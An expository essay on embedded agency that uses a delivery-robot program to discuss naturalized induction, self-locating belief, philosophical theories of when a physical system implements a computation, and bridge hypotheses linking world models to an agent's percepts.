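# How an agent should reason about whether, where and how often its own computation is running

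## Why an agent would need to ask whether it is running

An embedded agent is an agent whose own computation is a physical process inside the world it reasons about. Humans are embedded agents, and so is any running decision-making program. The standard mathematical models of ideal reasoning instead describe a reasoner that is outside the world and exchanges signals with it, so it has no reason to ask where in the world it is, or whether it is there at all. Naturalized induction is the attempt to predict from data while treating one's own computation as one more process in the world. According to Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction*, the reasoner should also be able to treat its data and conclusions as reducible to the physical objects it believes in.

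Suppose a program drives a delivery robot, and engineers also test it in a simulator whose images are indistinguishable from those of the robot's camera. Given an image of an empty road, the program must output either "drive" or "stop". The image may come from the camera of the real robot standing at a kerb, from the simulator alone, or from both at once. The program may also not be running on that image at all, because the engineers have cancelled the test and the robot's battery is flat.

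The program faces four separate questions: whether anything is running it on this image, how many runs there are, which of them is this one, and how the answers should affect whether it drives. For example, if the engineers truthfully tell both the robot and the simulator that both are active, the program learns that there are exactly two runs but still can't tell whether it is steering a real vehicle.

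Assigning a probability to each possibility wouldn't settle the choice either. The two runs have the same input, so they give the same output. If the engineers scrap any version that drives badly in the simulator, choosing "drive" has consequences both on the road and in the test report. Decision theories disagree about whether identical copies can make use of the fact that they decide alike. According to *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011), the dispute is between causal decision theory, which values an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it is evidence for.

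*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes a more hostile version of the case. An imaginary AI, Kappa, does not know in advance whether it exists in our universe or in a simulation that another agent set up to influence what it does.

### Programs, histories and policies

A program is a list of instructions, and a run is an event that carries them out, such as a stretch of electrical activity in a chip. The relation between a run and its program is called instantiation. A program can have no runs, one run or many.

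Let *G* be the robot's program. Its input at any moment is a history *h*, the sequence of actions and percepts so far. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a percept consists of an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Given *h*, the program outputs the action *G*(*h*).

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Even tiny problems have many policies. With two actions, two percepts and three decisions to make, the agent might have to act after any of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories, so there are 2²¹ policies, about two million. Most of a policy is never used, because it includes entries for percepts that never arrive, and even for histories in which the agent did something that the same policy rules out.

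A copy is one physical run of the program on a particular history. The copies in the robot and the simulator share the same history as long as their images match. If a pigeon lands in front of the real camera and the simulator has no pigeon, the histories diverge. The program and its policy haven't changed, but the two copies may now give different actions, and each has some evidence about whether it is in the robot or the simulator.

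### The Cartesian model

Models that leave the agent outside the world are called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Kosoy and Appel define the framework by two assumptions, that the universe divides sharply into agent and environment and that the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a barrier between agent and environment with two slits, one for sensory data and one for motor signals. A video game player is in a similar position, because the player watches the screen and presses buttons but nothing in the game can rewrite the player.

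The mathematics of such agents goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 asked how to predict the next symbol in a sequence when any computable process might be producing it. His answer was the universal prior, which gives more weight to data that shorter programs produce. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Here *x* is a finite string of data and *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The sum covers every program *p* that makes *U* print something beginning with *x* (the asterisk stands for whatever comes next), and *l*(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. A program of 10 bits contributes 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and a program of 13 bits contributes an eighth of that. Equivalently, ξ(*x*) is the probability that *U*'s output starts with *x* when coin flips determine each bit of its program. To predict, the reasoner discards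 every program whose output disagrees with the data and averages the predictions of the rest by weight. Some programs stop printing, so the weights of the possible next symbols can add up to less than the weight of the string so far. An assignment of probabilities that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

Marcus Hutter added actions. His ideal agent, AIXI, chooses its action at time *k* by a formula that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give in *Embedded Agency* as

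$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program for an environment. Given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it prints the observations *o* and rewards *r* that the agent would receive. The length of *q* in bits is ℓ(*q*), and the last sum uses these lengths to give the prior weight of one particular course of events. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step *k* to the final step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima cover the future steps. Each sum adds over the percepts that might arrive, by weight, and each maximum picks the best action in reply. The "arg max" returns the action at time *k* that begins the best plan.

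In this formula, the environment *q* receives actions as inputs, as a game receives button presses, and does not include whatever produces them. AIXI's hypotheses therefore predict its percepts but don't specify which process in the world is computing its choices. No environment it considers could contain AIXI anyway, because every *q* is computable and AIXI is not.

Making the agent computable does not solve the problem by itself. Soares considers a predictor that assigns probability only to environments that need at most *t* steps of computation per turn. The predictor needs more than *t* steps per turn to go through all of these environments, and any world that contains the predictor needs at least as many steps as it does. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to every world it could be in.

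AIXI can still predict its camera images well, even if the true world is not among its hypotheses. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a reasoner with the universal prior falls behind any computable predictor by no more than the negative logarithm of that predictor's prior weight. A rival that takes 1,000 bits to specify can therefore beat it by only about 1,000 bits of surprise over all time. But this guarantee covers only predictions. The optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and an agent smaller than its world isn't justified in assuming that. Even with a perfect forecast of the next image, the robot's program would be just as unsure whether the image was reaching one copy or two.

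In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told the podcast host Filan that the Cartesian boundary also leaves no room for the agent's creation, destruction or modification. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence as an axiom, so it gives no extra weight to a theory, such as evolution, for explaining how reasoners came to exist.

### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Agents like her have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These features are related. For example, a world sufficiently larger than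 Emmy may contain other copies of her, in which case her output enters the world at more than one place.

Demski and Garrabrant sort the open problems into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (handing one's goals to a more capable successor) and subsystem alignment (keeping one's own parts from working at cross purposes). The question of whether anything is running the robot's program belongs to naturalized induction, a part of embedded world-models that they define as the problem that an agent must include its model of itself in its model of the world. The number of runs falls under anthropic reasoning, another part of embedded world-models, which they define as reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist. How the robot should choose is a question for decision theory, where they ask whether one of two robots with the same code and experiences should act as though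 it controlled both.

The classification is convenient, but the problems depend on each other. Soares asks which environments a naturalized reasoner should consider. Including every computable world would be odd, since almost none of them contain the reasoner's algorithm. But restricting the list to worlds that do contain it requires defining what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm, and he reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalise. Until that is done, anthropic reasoning has nothing definite to count. The agent would still need a bridge hypothesis, an uncertain belief about how physical states correspond to its percepts and actions.

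### Beliefs about the world and about one's place in it

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Most credences are about what the world is like, but a self-locating credence is about who, where or when one is. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the difference with a story about two gods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

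Lewis proposed spreading credence over centred worlds, which are pairs of a world and an individual in it. Suppose the robot's program knows that the robot is active and that the simulator may be active too. There are then two possible worlds but three centred ones: the robot without a simulation, the robot alongside a simulation, and the simulated run. Giving each world a credence of one half does not settle how to divide the second world's half between the two copies of the program in it. It is also debatable whether the second world should get more than half because it contains more copies.

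Sometimes no single probability seems warranted. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and an agent can represent it with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that together stand for its belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The committee then needs a rule for acting. Under the rule that matters most here, it chooses the option with the best worst case, meaning the option whose lowest expected value among the members is highest.

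Suppose driving on earns 15 points if only the simulator is running, where nobody can get hurt, and loses 10 if the robot is on a real road. Stopping scores 0 either way. If *p* is the probability that the robot is on the road, driving has an expected value of 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 15 − 25*p*. Let the credal set contain every *p* from 0.2 to 0.7. The expected value of driving then ranges from −2.5 to 10. An agent following the rule would stop, because the worst case for driving is below the 0 it would get by stopping. An agent that averaged the range into a single credence of 0.45 would expect 3.75 points from driving and would drive.

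As Kosoy explained to Filan, the cautious agent's expected score is guaranteed to be at least the worst case it planned for, whichever distribution in the set is the true one. But the agent gives up 10 expected points if *p* is really 0.2.

Philosophers disagree about how to choose with a credal set. In a well-known problem due to Adam Elga, an agent is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An agent that judges each bet separately by its worst case, −10, refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent that applies the same rule to whole policies compares accepting both with refusing both, and accepts both. This gives an agent that uses the worst-case rule a reason to choose policies rather than single acts.

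### Why "I think, so I am running" settles little

Descartes found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking. A program might seem able to conclude in the same way that something must be running it, since it is working out what to do.

But *G*(*h*) is a mathematical fact. If the robot's instructions lead from the image of an empty road to "stop", they do so whether or not any chip carries them out, just as 2 + 2 is 4 in a universe without calculators. The same is true of every intermediate step. If one of those steps is the sentence "I am running", the computation includes that sentence when the robot is at the kerb, when only the simulator is active, and when the battery is flat, so the sentence doesn't show whether anything is running the computation.

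One can fairly reply that the sentence is true every time it physically occurs, since nobody is there to be misled where nothing runs the program. But the inference shows only that there is at least one run, not how many there are or whether this one is in the robot. It is also little help in choosing a policy, since a policy must have an entry for the empty road even if no copy ever sees one.

Kosoy and Appel therefore distinguish what every program outputs, including the agent's own, from which programs the physical world runs. In a discussion of the theory, Kosoy remarked that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. She argued that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about a program's result to ask meaningfully whether the program is running. The idea is that a physical process reveals a computation when the process would have gone differently had the result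 been different, and an agent already certain of the result has no alternative to compare. The bridge transform, the central operation of their theory, makes this comparison precise.

A program's output can also matter when it is doubtful that anything runs the program. Filan raised with Kosoy the case of an opponent who has the agent's source code and reasons about what the agent will do, perhaps without ever executing the code. The opponent's move and the agent's payoff both depend on *G*(*h*). Whether the opponent's reasoning counts as running *G* depends on what it takes for a physical process to carry out a computation.

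## What it takes for a physical process to run a computation

The mathematical theory of computation describes abstract machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains, the theory does not cover how those machines relate to concrete systems such as computers and brains. Philosophers usually call this relation implementation, and "instantiation" means the same thing.

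### The simple mapping account

One natural answer is the simple mapping account, on which a system runs a computation if its physical states can be matched to the computation's states so that they occur in the right order. Curtis-Trudel (2024) explains the right order in *Computation in Context*. If the computation goes from state *m*₁ to *m*₂, a system in a physical state that matches *m*₁ must go into one that matches *m*₂. In an ordinary chip, engineers match a range of high voltages to 1 and a range of low voltages to 0. On this account, the chip runs a program if its voltages change as the program's 1s and 0s do.

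The easiest computations to test are finite-state automata, which have a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a very simple robot with no input might cycle through three states, LOOK, DECIDE and MOVE, in that order whatever happens nearby.

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system runs every automaton of this kind. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof, which works as follows for the toy robot:

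1. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's maximal state at an instant is its complete physical condition. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it.
2. Group the maximal states by the minute in which they occur. Call the groups *s*₁ to *s*₇. No maximal state repeats, so the groups don't overlap.
3. Match the groups to the automaton's states in whatever order the automaton needs. LOOK is "*s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇", DECIDE is "*s*₂ or *s*₅", and MOVE is "*s*₃ or *s*₆".
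4. Check the transitions. Each time the rock was in LOOK it went on to DECIDE, then to MOVE, then back to LOOK. By the simple mapping account, the rock ran the robot's automaton.

The last column of the table matches the same seven minutes to Putnam's own example, an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

| Minute starting | Rock | Toy robot | Putnam's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | LOOK | A |
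| 12:01 | *s*₂ | DECIDE | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | MOVE | A |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | LOOK | B |
| 12:04 | *s*₅ | DECIDE | A |
| 12:05 | *s*₆ | MOVE | B |
| 12:06 | *s*₇ | LOOK | A |

The proof doesn't depend on the rock or on the choice of automaton. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "*s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇" isn't a real state, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. A computer's "1" likewise groups together a vast number of different arrangements of electrons.

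John Searle argued that the wall behind his desk is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running any program. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer and is not an intrinsic feature of the world. Searle gave no proof, but according to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Jack Copeland later supplied one for a machine whose memory registers may sit in different parts of the wall at different times.

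Shagrir points out that if Putnam and Searle are right, a rock factors numbers by a slow algorithm and a fast one at the same time, so computer scientists have no reason to look for better algorithms. Every stone by the roadside would also be a copy of the delivery robot's program, on every history at once. The answer to "is anything running me?" would then always be yes, and a count of copies would carry no information.

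### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers argues that a system runs an automaton only if it would make the right transitions however it came to be in a given state. The rock fails this test because its table covers only what happened, and because even the transitions it did make were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that belongs to none of the seven groups. Putnam had argued that each state determines the next, but his argument takes the outside influences during the next minute as given, and those could have been different.

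The rock also lacks the transitions the automaton never used. Suppose the toy robot has a fourth state, FAULT, and stays in it once it enters. The rock was never in FAULT during the seven minutes, so no state of the rock corresponds to FAULT, and nothing makes it true that the rock would have stayed in that state. The rock reproduces one trace of the automaton, which is the sequence of states on a single run.

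Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument himself. His system has two parts: a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's successive states map to LOOK, DECIDE, MOVE and so on. When the dial is at 2, they all map to FAULT, so if the system had been in FAULT, it would have stayed there. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input, and scratches on a rock can serve as the dial.

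Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to be interesting. Each state has exactly one successor, so the structure is a few unbranching sequences that end in loops. A videotape of someone's life could also go through the right sequence of states.

An automaton with inputs can branch. In DECIDE, an image of an empty road might lead to MOVE and an image of a pedestrian back to LOOK. A clock can't implement this branching because the images don't affect its state, but a system that logs every image it receives can. Each sequence of images leaves such a system in a different physical state, which we can map to the state that the automaton would have reached after those images. All the required transitions then hold, including those for images the system never received. Chalmers shows that a system with such a log and a dial runs every automaton that has the same inputs and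 outputs as the system.

Chalmers's example is a device that outputs 0 whatever it receives. By his definition, adding a log and a dial to the device would make it run a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. Chalmers found this result "quite counterintuitive" but accepted that it followed from his definition. According to Shagrir, he added in a later reply to critics that the log and the dial must be causally connected to the outputs.

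In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) rejects the appeal to what would have happened and argues that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the trace of an automaton executing a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it is enough to trouble anyone who thinks that only actual events matter. Suppose a chip runs the delivery robot's program *G*, and its circuit for recognising pigeons has burnt out. On an empty road the circuit would have stayed idle anyway, so the chip goes through exactly the same steps as an undamaged one. It is odd to think that the damage could stop it from running *G*. Chalmers mentions a similar puzzle from Tim Maudlin about conscious experience and leaves it for separate treatment.

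The puzzle has less force for an agent that is choosing a policy. A policy also covers histories that never occur, so the agent is asking in part what the chip would do if a pigeon were in view, which the rock's trace doesn't show.

### Separate working parts

Chalmers's main fix is to require internal structure. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of substates, like the contents of the cells in a computer's memory. To run such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each item on the list and make the right transition from every combination of substates.

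Chalmers's definition is much harder to satisfy by clever labelling. A memory with 20 two-valued cells has 2²⁰ total states, about a million. Under the simple mapping account, Putnam could label each of these states separately. Under Chalmers's definition, he gets only 40 labels, one for each value of each cell, and all million combinations must then behave correctly.

The logging trick still works in principle, but the logs would grow too fast for any realistic system. If each part logs only its own past, it can't respond to the other parts as the automaton requires, so each part must log the past of all of them. With three parts, the logs triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start. Chalmers concedes that an imaginary system that grew like this would count as running the automaton, although he thinks it shouldn't. He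 suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each type of transition, but doesn't say exactly what that means.

The definition may also exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space, so a given item has no fixed region. Chalmers proposes that the hardware runs a more complicated automaton, and that the intended program follows from that automaton by pure mathematics. The robot's program probably runs on such a computer, so it needs some provision like this.

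Shagrir judges that Chalmers has gone a long way towards blocking the triviality results. He thinks anyone who still believes that rocks run every program needs a new proof, and he knows of none. A rock still runs some very simple automata, such as one with a single state, but Shagrir regards this as harmless because the rock still differs from a laptop in what it runs. Some critics hold that Chalmers's conditions achieve little without further limits on which physical states can be grouped together.

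### Limits on the mapping

Several proposals restrict the grouping directly. Copeland rules out labels that someone assigns after the process has run. Whoever fills in the toy robot's column in the table above has to work out the automaton's states first and then copy them in beside the rock's, so that person does all the computing. Matthias Scheutz would take the groups from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. He would also require that the automaton be no more complex than the one that captures the system's whole causal structure under that grouping. Mechanistic accounts, such as Marcin Miłkowski's, accept only groups that belong to the causal structure of a mechanism.

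Others require the physical states to represent something. This easily rules out a rock, whose states don't stand for LOOK or MOVE. But for every object in its world model that might be running a program, an agent would then have to work out what, if anything, the object's states represent.

Anderson and Piccinini offer a more exact restriction, called physical-computational equivalence, in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). The physical states must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational states do. Kersten (2026), in a review titled *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini use this condition to reject a construction in Chalmers's style. Under this condition, the logging device isn't running the toy robot's automaton. Knowing that the robot is in LOOK doesn't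 reveal which images it has seen, but the log that matches LOOK contains them all, so it carries too much information.

### Several computations at once

None of these restrictions guarantees that a system runs only one program. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electrical gate with two inputs. The gate emits more than 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If anything above 5 volts counts as a 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If anything above 2.5 volts counts as a 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

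| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | 1 means above 5 | 1 means above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 3 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Unlike Putnam's rock, the gate is reliable, works for all inputs and uses a single physical quantity. Shagrir argues that engineers could build large machines from such gates, and that each machine would run two equally complex automata at once. He gives a construction but says he has no general mathematical proof. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, use the name Multiple-Computations Theorem for the general claim that some systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation in the same physical process. They regard the claim as uncontroversial and trace it to statistical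 mechanics, where physicists can group a system's exact states into coarser ones in infinitely many ways.

The most awkward case for a program counting its own copies is a machine that runs the *same* program twice at once. Shagrir describes a gate that computes AND under both of two voltage thresholds. If both inputs are 3 volts, the gate computes 0 AND 0 under the higher threshold and 1 AND 1 under the lower one. Two thresholds aren't enough for every program, because an inverter that received 3 volts would have to emit a voltage that counts as 1 under the higher threshold and 0 under the lower one, which is impossible. Four voltage levels solve the problem, since each level can stand for a pair of bits, one for each run. A chip with four levels could run *G* on an empty road and on a crowded one at the same time, in the same wires, which would count as two copies in the terms used here.

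A gate's surroundings may not settle which computation it is really running. If Shagrir's first gate drives a wheel, one might say that 1 is whatever makes the wheel turn. Shagrir replies that the wheel might turn slowly between 2.5 and 5 volts and fast above 5, so "turning" could mean any movement or only fast movement. Hemmo and Shenker argue that this problem is general, because whatever reads the gate is also a physical system with many properties, and different properties of the reader respond to different properties of the gate. Adding another device to choose between them repeats the problem.

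They propose solving this by identifying mental states with particular physical properties of the brain, so that an observer's experience picks out one computation. They accept that the same type of mental state then could not occur in a different physical medium. The proposal is therefore of little use to an agent that identifies itself with a program and wonders whether it is in a robot or a simulator.

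Anderson and Piccinini, by contrast, hold that physical computation is determinate. On a strict reading of their condition, Shagrir's gate seems to be a three-valued gate that computes neither AND nor OR. An output of 7 volts shows that both inputs were high, while a 1 from an OR gate shows only that at least one was. But the exact output voltage of an ordinary chip's gate may also depend slightly on its inputs, so a very strict reading could exclude ordinary computers. The chip with four levels would apparently still meet the condition twice, provided its two runs are independent, because the second bit of each pair carries no information about the first run.

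Even if the theorem is true, "is this chip running *G*?" can have a definite answer, although "which program is this chip running?" may have several correct ones. Chalmers makes this point about Searle's wall, arguing that an observer may choose among several true descriptions of a system but doesn't decide whether a description is true. Curtis-Trudel argues that even if every system runs every computation in some sense, saying that a system runs a particular one, relative to a specific way of regarding it, is far from trivial. The agent should therefore ask whether something runs *G* under a code that the agent fixed before looking at the data. The theorem does undermine the assumption that there is one copy per machine.

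### Whether the answer has to be yes or no

Chalmers requires the right transitions in "all (or perhaps most)" situations, so his definition is less precise than it looks. Any real chip will fail in some situations, such as under water, and the chip with the burnt-out pigeon circuit fails in somewhat more. There is no obvious number of failures at which a chip stops running *G*.

Anderson and Piccinini grade claims about computation as weak, robust or strong. According to Kersten, a claim is weak if there is a mapping that respects the system's physical laws, robust if the mapping also has physical-computational equivalence, and strong if an agent could use the system to compute. The strong grade matters less here because an agent reasoning about whether it is running doesn't need to know whether anybody would find the run useful.

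The degree to which a process runs a computation is different from an agent's degree of belief that it does. An agent may be 50% confident that a distant chip runs *G* perfectly, and more evidence will resolve that uncertainty. But if the agent is certain that the chip carries out half of *G*'s transitions, there may be nothing left to find out.

For some decisions, the agent doesn't need to settle whether a damaged chip is a full copy. On an empty road, the damaged chip outputs *G*(*h*) just as an undamaged one would, so the program can work out how its choice will affect the traffic either way. Counting copies is harder. With a strict threshold, one more burnt-out transistor can reduce the number of copies by one. With degrees, there are fractional copies, and the agent needs a rule for how they affect its credences and values. A yes-or-no threshold could be enough for a theory that only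 counts copies in undamaged computers, but degrees seem better for a theory that covers every process in the universe, since many of those processes will be borderline cases.

### A computer, a rock and a lookup table

A usable criterion must count an ordinary computer that executes *G* as running *G*, even if the computer moves its data around and runs other programs at the same time. Chalmers's definition meets this requirement only with his two-stage repair. The criterion must also not count a rock as running *G*, although the rock may run something trivial. The simple mapping account fails this second test, and Chalmers's definition passes it for any rock that could physically exist.

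The third object is a giant lookup table that lists *G*'s output for every history. It gives the same answers as *G* without going through *G*'s intermediate steps. If the robot's camera could produce 1,000 different images, a table covering ten steps would need about 10³⁰ entries. Under Chalmers's criterion for simple automata with inputs, an infinite table would run *G*. He is unsure about a finite table, because its transitions fail once the entries run out. Under his criterion for combinatorial automata, the table doesn't run *G* if *G* has any complicated internal structure, because no parts of the table interact as *G*'s memory cells do.

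It is not clear whether an agent should want to count the table as running *G*. If copies matter because of what happens inside them, the missing steps are a good reason not to count it. But somebody had to fill in the table, presumably by running *G* on every history, so its entry for the empty road is "drive" only if *G* outputs "drive". A robot that steers by the table therefore does whatever *G* would choose, and an agent running *G* has to take that robot into account when it chooses. Kosoy and Appel's test of whether a process would have gone differently is sensitive to this kind of dependence.

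## Linking a model of the world to the agent's own experience

Suppose the delivery robot's program had a complete and correct theory of physics and knew the state of every particle in the universe. It still couldn't predict its next camera image from these alone, because the theory gives particle positions or field values, while the program's data are pixels. It would also need to know which particles make up its camera and which of their states count as a bright pixel.

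The essay *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction, which is prediction with the universal prior) divides the model behind such a prediction into three parts: a physical model of reality, a pointer to one region of space-time, and a rule that gives the observations at whatever region the pointer picks out. For the robot, the pointer would pick out the light sensor behind its lens, and the rule might be a table matching voltages to brightness levels. The agent also needs a translation in the other direction, from its actions to physical events such as signals to a motor, as Kosoy and Appel note in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The agent's bridge hypotheses are its beliefs about both translations.

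### An agent in a grid of nine tiles

Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses through an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai's data are a sequence of colours, cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M), and it has to predict the next four:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai believes that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change step by step according to fixed rules. The grid is 3 × 3, each tile is white, grey or black, and Cai is the black tile in the centre. Tiles don't affect each other diagonally, so Cai's data can come only from the four tiles that share an edge with it. Cai supposes that each group of four colours in its data shows its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order.

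The rules of the grid don't mention cyan or any other colour, so Cai needs a bridge. Hypothesis A has a simple one, on which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated:

- Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black.
- A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

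Hypothesis B's only physical rule is that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades. Its bridge is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as a black one does.

The table applies both hypotheses to the data. Each grid lists its rows from top to bottom, with w for white, g for grey and b for black. "Exchange" means that every grey tile next to a white one turns white, and every white tile next to a grey one turns grey.

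| Step | Colours seen | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | www / wbg / bbb | www / wbg / bbb |
| 2 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | wwg / wbw / bbb |
| 3 | CYCM | wbw / wbg / bbb | wgw / wbg / bbb |
| 4 | CYYY | wwg / wbw / bbb | gwg / wbw / bbb |
| 5 | not yet seen | wbw / wbg / bbb (CYCM) | wgw / gbg / bbb (CMCM) |

Both hypotheses predict all sixteen colours correctly, but from step 3 they describe different worlds. At that step the northern tile is black under A and grey under B, but Cai sees cyan either way. Under B, the grey spreads to the upper left corner at step 4 and reaches the western tile at step 5. Cai would then see magenta there, whereas A predicts yellow. Until step 5, a wrong bridge could lead Cai to the wrong laws of nature, and its data would not reveal the mistake.

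### How much freedom to give a bridge

Cai might choose between the hypotheses by their length, as the universal prior does. Suppose that A takes 60 bits for its physics and 20 for its bridge, and that B takes 30 and 35. B is 15 bits shorter in total, so if every bit halves a hypothesis's weight, B starts out about 33,000 times as probable as A. But if each bit of bridge counts as three bits of physics, the totals are 120 for A and 135 for B, and A starts out more probable by the same factor. Cai's next glance would refute at least one of the two, but the weight given to bridge bits would still affect the relative probabilities of the hypotheses that remained.

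If an agent penalizes complicated bridges too lightly, it can fit any world to any data. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Putnam used a similar trick to argue that a rock runs every automaton, by labeling the rock's physical states to match the automaton's. An apricot bridge for the robot would have to list every image the camera had recorded, so it would be about as long as the data and would give no reason to expect any particular image next.

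If the agent penalises complicated bridges too heavily, it will conclude that the world consists of things structured like its own sensations, because the bridge can then be as short as "whatever exists is what I experience". For the robot, the world would be a flat array of pixels. A lorry that passed behind a wall would stop existing, and the laws of nature would need a special clause to explain why a similar lorry appeared at the other end.

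Bensinger doesn't offer a formula for the right balance, and lists "first-person reductionism", which includes defining reasonable prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses, among the open subproblems of naturalized induction. Separating bridges from physics is also awkward. The workings of a camera lens could go into either part, and moving them would change the hypothesis's weight if the two parts were penalized differently.

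### Why the designers can't settle the bridge in advance

Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the agent one bridge as an axiom. Bensinger objects that the designers are uncertain how an AI's percepts arise from physics, and that preventing the AI from revising their bridge wouldn't make it correct.

The axiom may also be correct at first and become wrong later. Suppose the robot's axiom is that a high voltage on a certain wire means a bright pixel, and engineers then fit a new camera that uses high voltages for dark pixels. At noon, the sky now appears black and the shadows appear white. A program that could revise its bridge would soon suspect the camera, but a program with the axiom has to explain the images by changing its model of the physical world, perhaps by supposing that the sun has gone out and the shadows have started to glow.

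Bridges also have to cover the agent's own hardware. For example, an agent may be able to sense how much memory it is using. Bensinger points out that such a reading is evidence about the world, because it shows that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory. If engineers add more memory or a new kind of sensor, the agent may have new types of percepts that even a well-designed set of bridge hypotheses might not predict. A complete bridge would also specify which physical states give the agent no percepts. The agent has to get that part right in advance because it can't learn from being destroyed.

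### Soares's version of the induction problem

Soares tried to state the whole task as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his. Solomonoff's problem needs three choices: which environments are possible, how to score an agent's predictions in each, and how much weight each environment gets. In Soares's notation, an agent *A* that predicts one bit at a time has the total score

$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle} \sum_{t} \big[M_t \log A_t + (1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

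The environment *M* is any machine that prints bits, and ⟨*M*⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify it. *M*ₜ is the bit it prints at time *t*, and *A*ₜ is the probability the agent gave to that bit being 1. If the bit is 1, the bracket reduces to log *A*ₜ. With logarithms to base 2, the agent scores 0 if it was certain and right, −1 if it gave the printed bit a probability of 50%, and about −6.6 if it gave it 1%.

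Soares wanted a similar score for an agent that has to infer a universe that contains and computes it. This makes all three choices difficult. The set of environments should include only worlds that embed the agent's algorithm, and it should contain the real world, whose structure nobody knows for certain. Soares notes that physics looked Newtonian to scientists in past centuries, so designers who allowed only worlds that obey present-day physics might exclude the real one.

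Scoring is harder because the agent can change what it will observe. The robot could predict almost perfectly by parking in front of a blank wall. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict, or for building new sensors, but leaves both questions open. The third choice, the weights, should favour simple worlds, but it isn't obvious how to measure simplicity across a set of "possible realities" that may not all be computer programs.

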